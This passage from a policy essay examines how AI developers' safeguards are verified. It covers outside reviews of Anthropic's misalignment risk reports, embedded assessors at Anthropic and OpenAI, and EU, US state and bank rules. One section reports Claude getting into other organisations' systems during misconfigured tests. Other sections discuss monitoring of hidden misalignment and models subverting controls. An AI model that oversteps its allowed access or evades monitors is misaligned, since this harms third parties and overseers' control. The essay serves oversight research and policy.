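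METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards or the training meant to align them. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

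These findings are compatible because Anthropic's argument has several parts. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives eight claims in the relevant section. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. If the models lack covert capabilities, the risk is low whether or not the claim about safeguards is true.

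Some invented figures illustrate how little the safeguards may contribute. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that can cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards.

| | Chance that the model is able | Chance that it tries | Chance that the safeguards fail | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, mediocre safeguards | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Weak model, no safeguards | 1% | 10% | 100% | 0.1% |
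| Strong model, mediocre safeguards | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Strong model, good safeguards | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.08% |

With the weak model, removing the safeguards raises the overall risk by only 0.05 percentage points, so a reviewer can call the risk low without knowing whether the safeguards work. With the strong model, the risk is 50 times as high with mediocre safeguards as with good ones. A developer that took its low risk as proof of good safeguards would discover the mistake only after building a model that needed them.

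Anthropic accepts in its policy that the argument about misalignment may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and expects to need evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. That order is sensible, provided that nobody carries a "low" rating over to the next model without the reason for it. The bank can make the same mistake. If its assistant drafts only five disclosures a year, the total stays within the board's tolerance of ten even if the filter catches none of them, and the register should give the small number of drafts as the reason.

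Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This makes the finding of low risk weaker evidence, even if it is correct. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. A "low" result reduces the reviewer's estimate to about 2% if the methods also return "low" 20% of the time when the risk is high, but only to about 8% if they do so 70% of the time.

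METR's other reviews also assess a conclusion separately from the support for it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research, and Anthropic planned changes to the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An organisation that asks a reviewer only whether the risk is acceptable will miss disagreements like these.

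### From self-assessment to embedded assessors

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an example of assessment and review at three degrees of independence. One group of Anthropic staff wrote the assessment, two other employees reviewed it, and METR reviewed it from outside. Anthropic published all three documents, so readers can compare them.

Internal reviewers can often see more than outsiders, and they know which questions their colleagues would rather avoid. If they had no part in building the safeguard, they would satisfy Measure 1.3 of NIST's framework, and perhaps the independence enhancement to CA-2. But they work for the same company as the people they are reviewing and may own shares in it. The August 2026 Risk Report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review might catch errors, but there is reason to doubt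 a model's judgment about whether models like it are misaligned.

An outside reviewer's independence depends on the contract. METR based its October review entirely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The veto still matters because the public sees only the reviews that companies don't block. A reviewer who works only from the company's report also can't detect an omission unless it is evident from the text.

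Outside testing of a finished model has a similar limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Someone who tests only the released model can't check those procedures and controls. Apollo, a research organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Apollo now does such work, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

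Preparing material for an outsider can expose a failure before the outsider has to do anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which an evaluation partner's misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although the model had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, seven-month-old incident, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

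### What the embedded assessors may see and publish

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded assessors in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in the same month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on those terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

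| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
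| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, focused mainly on the absence of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gave equal weight to the company's power to redact. METR's first large assessment under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed that both matter. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information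 that could speed up other developers.

METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is much better than a silent redaction because readers know how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the reasoning themselves. Redaction was lighter in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been held back.

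OpenAI's terms are narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The non-profit will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception, so the pilot checks the company's evidence as much as its models. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the individual staff. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment.

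The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit if Apollo is right that severe risks can arise before release, because the public will have to judge from the released models. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its rule that Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI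 from rumour, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence from the employees most likely to know where a safeguard is weak.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A short delay is useful when a report describes an attack that still works, since the company can fix the fault first. But during the delay, users may keep relying on a safeguard the assessor knows is faulty.

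The "assessors" in the other two agreements do very different work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. It also expects to test the company's monitors again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to trust claims about them.

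NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

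A common scale would make such arrangements easier to compare. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, proposed one in January 2026. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A six-week pilot in which the company decides what the assessor sees would presumably rank near the bottom. The levels rank how much confidence an audit can justify, and a safeguard can pass or fail an audit at any level, so the bank would need to ask its supplier for both the level and the result.

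### Whether developers should judge their own safeguards

Developers have practical reasons for judging their own safeguards. They know their systems best, and no outsider can match that knowledge quickly. Anthropic describes its arrangement with METR as an attempt to close this gap.

Developers also have to act fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations of its Astra model "over the past few days". The night before publishing, the company concluded from these evaluations that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. A developer that waited that long to respond to such a result would leave a dangerous model under its old safeguards.

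Keeping the findings secure is a stronger reason. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological safeguard would help the next attacker, and Anthropic gives this as a reason it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It also wants to protect commercially sensitive information, such as how it trains its models. The danger to the public may justify withholding the details of an attack from everyone who doesn't need them. Commercial value is a reason to require an assessor to keep information confidential, but it doesn't explain why the company should make the final judgment on whether the safeguard works.

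Critics reply that a company can't judge its safeguards impartially when a failure would delay a product. Some extend the objection to the assessors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence standards for accountants.

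Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company, or with a family member, partner or housemate there, but they allow reviewers to have friends there. A stricter rule would be better in principle, but the people who know how to test frontier models often know each other, and Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review. METR's record is also some evidence that it reviews Anthropic independently. Since May, it has published three disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning and disclosed that the company redacted most of its best evidence.

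The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor over an unwelcome report, because the supervisor's power comes from the law. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw unless a law requires it to have an outside evaluator.

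## What laws and regulators accept as proof

A law could give an outside evaluator a role that the developer can't revoke, but few laws do. Most rules on AI ask for less, such as a published description of a company's safeguards or a record of its tests. The main ones differ in what they require and in who sees the evidence:

| Rule | What it requires of a safeguard | Who sees the evidence | Status in December 2026 |
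|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (high-risk systems) | Tests of the whole system against thresholds the provider sets beforehand | The provider, and authorities that ask | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice (the most capable models) | Documented adversarial testing and, under the Code, a result that meets the developer's own criteria | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases | Duties since August 2025, full enforcement since August 2026 |
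| California's SB 53 | A public account of how the developer assesses its safeguards | The public, with redactions, and state officials | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House testing framework | Unknown, and voluntary | The federal government | Finalised in August 2026, with key documents withheld |
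| OCC framework for bank examiners | Nothing enforceable, but examiners look for evidence that controls keep working | Examiners | Issued in November 2026 |
| Texas AI law | No test, but testing can support a defence in court | The attorney general, on demand | Took effect in January 2026 |

None of the published rules contains a number that a safeguard must reach.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

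Article 9 comes closest to requiring a verified control. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market or into service, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider therefore cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the score, which NIST's framework allows.

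The provider still chooses the thresholds, and they apply to the system as a whole. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers customers' questions, but it would be if the bank used it to assess loan applicants. The bank might then set thresholds for the accuracy of its credit decisions but none for its output filter. A regulator could object, because the tests must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't specify a catch rate. Article 9 also leaves open whether a threshold applies to the observed failure rate or to its upper bound, and the choice can determine whether a system passes.

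For most high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance and keeps signed test reports that the authorities can request. A company that buys the system gets instructions stating the accuracy to expect, but the people affected by the system's decisions don't see the test reports.

Providers do not have to do any of this yet. Article 9 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. If a bank says today that its system "complies with Article 9", it is describing preparation for a future duty.

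### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU did not postpone the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, noted that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, would still take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also widened that role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

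The testing duty in Article 55 requires a developer to carry out the test and record it. A developer whose red team broke every safeguard would have met that duty, but would still have to address the risk. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

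Signatories agree to make their safeguards robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning meant to remove refusals. They also evaluate whether the safeguards work as planned, how someone could get around them and whether they are likely to become less effective soon. The more the developer's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough this evaluation must be. This is sensible because a developer whose model is still weak can do less work on its filters until it builds a stronger one.

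The Code requires a signatory to test a model and lets it go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The signatory sets its own criteria for "acceptable", but it must write them down and include a safety margin, so the AI Office can at least compare the result with them.

The Code also expects independent outsiders, as well as the developer's own staff, to evaluate the model. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. This expectation gives outside evaluators a firmer position than an invitation alone would, though the developer still chooses them. Their findings go into a report for the AI Office, and the public may get a summary.

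The bank's supplier probably has to write such a report if it sells a leading model in Europe. But the report, like the developers' own frameworks, would cover severe harm rather than leaked account numbers.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. It must explain how the developer reviews, before deployment, whether its mitigations are adequate, and how it uses third parties to assess how well they work. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

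SB 53 sets no minimum for outside testing, so a developer could lawfully state that no outside evaluator helped assess a particular model. The law also does not require mitigations to reach any particular result.

Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This makes promises enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. The attorney general could use test results to check a promise that filters would stop 99% of a named set of attacks, but a breach would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only that its filters would be "appropriately robust".

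SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may help with verification, because a developer can't safely claim to have tested a safeguard that it has only switched on. Readers would find it hard to catch such a claim, because developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. But employees would know, and SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers.

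New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The record-keeping duty would have been particularly useful, since nobody can repeat a test from a published summary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that moved it much closer to California's law.

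### The unpublished White House framework

The federal government also tests frontier models but has shared very little about how. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework gives the government a 30-day preview of new models. The benchmarks and thresholds are secret. The framework itself isn't classified, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it.

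That month the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the documents under freedom of information law. But the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Test questions can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer can't tune its model to questions it hasn't seen. That reason doesn't apply to the test procedure or to what happens to a model that does badly. The thresholds might only define which models the framework covers, in which case they wouldn't concern safeguards. If the bank's supplier says that its model has been through federal testing, the bank learns only that the government examined it.

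Independence is also an issue for government testers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. These officials don't work for the developers, but the White House office may not welcome results that conflict with its own AI policy.

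### What a bank examiner may ask for

The OCC is the regulator most relevant to the bank's assistant. Its framework for examiners covers customer service, and the framework's "assurance" pillar is about evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". However, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks are not expected to use the framework to assess themselves.

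In April 2026, the OCC and two other federal regulators updated their guidance on how banks should manage model risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the new guidance isn't enforceable and that, according to the OCC, it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. An opinion article in American Banker argued that the OCC was right to remove rules that didn't fit these systems but wrong not to replace them, because examiners would still ask each bank how it tests and monitors the systems. The November framework partly fills this gap by giving banks a better idea of what examiners might ask.

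How much evidence an examiner wants will depend on how the AI is used. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By this reasoning, the bank's assistant deserves fairly close attention even though it can't move money, because it reads sensitive records and the bank can't take back a disclosure. Morrison Foerster lists data sensitivity and reversibility among the factors a bank may consider, and reports that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is.

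The assurance pillar has four components. For the filter, an examiner could reasonably turn them into these requests:

1. Testing: show the latest full test, including the threshold, the number of attempts and every failure.
2. Documentation and auditability: show which versions of the model and the filter the bank tested, and keep the records of tests that the filter failed.
3. Third-party and vendor risk: show when the supplier last changed the model, and whether the bank has tested the filter since.
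4. Internal audit and independent challenge: show that somebody who did not build or tune the filter has questioned the test plan, for example by asking why it leaves out the voice channel.

The risk manager's answer that the filter is on would not satisfy any of these requests. But an examiner could read "operate effectively" as narrowly as many SOC 2 auditors do, and accept a month of logs showing that the filter ran. The framework gives some support for asking for more. A month of logs is least likely to contain the rare events that could cause serious harm, and according to Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests that monitoring may cover those events as well as average performance.

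An examiner who finds no evidence can't cite a breach of the framework, because it sets no requirements, but can turn to older rules that do. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial companies, federal regulators set security guidelines that require banks to test their key controls regularly, as often as the bank's own risk assessment indicates. People independent of those who run the security programme should carry out or review the tests. The guidelines don't mention AI, but a filter that protects customers' data is plausibly a key control. They therefore give the examiner a clearer basis for requiring a test of the bank's filter than most laws about AI do.

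Customers won't see the answers, because examiners' findings are confidential.

### What complying with a framework means in Texas

Texas's AI law gives companies a legal reason to test by attaching legal protection to testing and to NIST's guidance. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mostly bans deliberate harms, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The attorney general enforces it, and Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company can cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it can't. A leak of customer data would normally fall under other laws, so these protections would do little for the bank if its filter failed.

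A company may escape liability if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. The law also protects a company that "substantially" complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

Lawyers describe this second protection differently. DLA Piper and Greenberg Traurig treat compliance with a framework as a defence of its own. *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted* lists it as one of four ways a company might discover a violation. The National Law Review describes a weaker benefit, where compliance may create a presumption of reasonable care that the other side can rebut.

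These readings would lead to different results for a company that had followed the Profile on paper but never tested its safeguards. If compliance is a complete defence, the missing test might not matter. If the company must discover the violation, it has no protection, because it found nothing. If compliance only creates a presumption, the attorney general could try to rebut it by showing that nobody had tested the safeguard.

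A court would have to decide what it means to comply with the Profile, which is voluntary and sets no threshold for compliance. A company could say that it complied because it considered each of the Profile's suggestions and wrote down why it rejected most of them. The attorney general could reply that the Profile recommends red-teaming and regular checks of security measures, and that a company that did neither had not "substantially" complied. The attorney general's argument seems better, but the Profile doesn't settle the matter. A court would probably hear experts on what similar companies do, so an untested filter might look normal if most of those companies never test theirs.

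The phrase "another recognised framework" broadens the Texas defence further. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify, and a company can hold that certificate with a filter that nobody has tested against attack. Because the law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's guidance, NIST can also change the defence by revising that voluntary guidance, without any vote in Texas.

### Whether a safe harbour rewards real tests

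A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The argument for offering one for testing is that prosecutors can use test records against the company that keeps them. A report of three failures in 300 attempts, for example, can serve as evidence that the company knew its safeguard was faulty. Lawyers might well advise a company not to test so that no such report exists, which would make everyone less safe.

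The Texas law reduces this problem in two ways. A company that finds a violation by testing can use the discovery in its defence. The attorney general also can't seek a civil penalty over a system the company hasn't deployed, so a red team can look for faults before release without creating that kind of liability.

The testing defence gives companies some reason to test more, because a company must discover the violation to qualify. This reduces the risk that companies will run token tests to earn the protection. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, a test of 20 attempts has an 18% chance of finding a failure, while a test of 300 has a 95% chance. A law that protected anyone who had run a test and found nothing would encourage token tests, since the simplest way to find nothing is to make 20 easy attempts.

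If compliance alone is enough for the framework defence, there is a greater risk that a company will spend its money on documentation and leave the safeguard untested. Skipping the tests would also make the company less likely to find anything embarrassing.

The testing defence has weaknesses too. In the wording DLA Piper quotes, it protects a company that discovers a violation, with no mention of fixing it. Companies get 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general acts, and according to Greenberg Traurig, that process includes revising internal policies to prevent another. A revised policy shows that the company has documented a fix, but only a retest would show that the fix works. The law also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way. That may be fair, but it gives the company little reason to test for jailbreaks, which are how outsiders usually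 get a system to do something prohibited.

A safe harbour for testing is probably worth having, because many companies don't test at all. It would be safer if a company had to fix any fault it found and retest before claiming protection, and if the protection covered only penalties. A customer whose salary details leaked has suffered the same harm whether or not the bank found the fault first, and should still be able to claim compensation.

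Someone also has to review the test. According to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, the state attorney general can demand a system's performance metrics, its known limitations, a high-level description of its safeguards and other relevant documents during an investigation. That should let the attorney general distinguish a test with 20 easy attempts from one with 300 serious attempts, provided that the attorney general requests the test records and the company has kept them.
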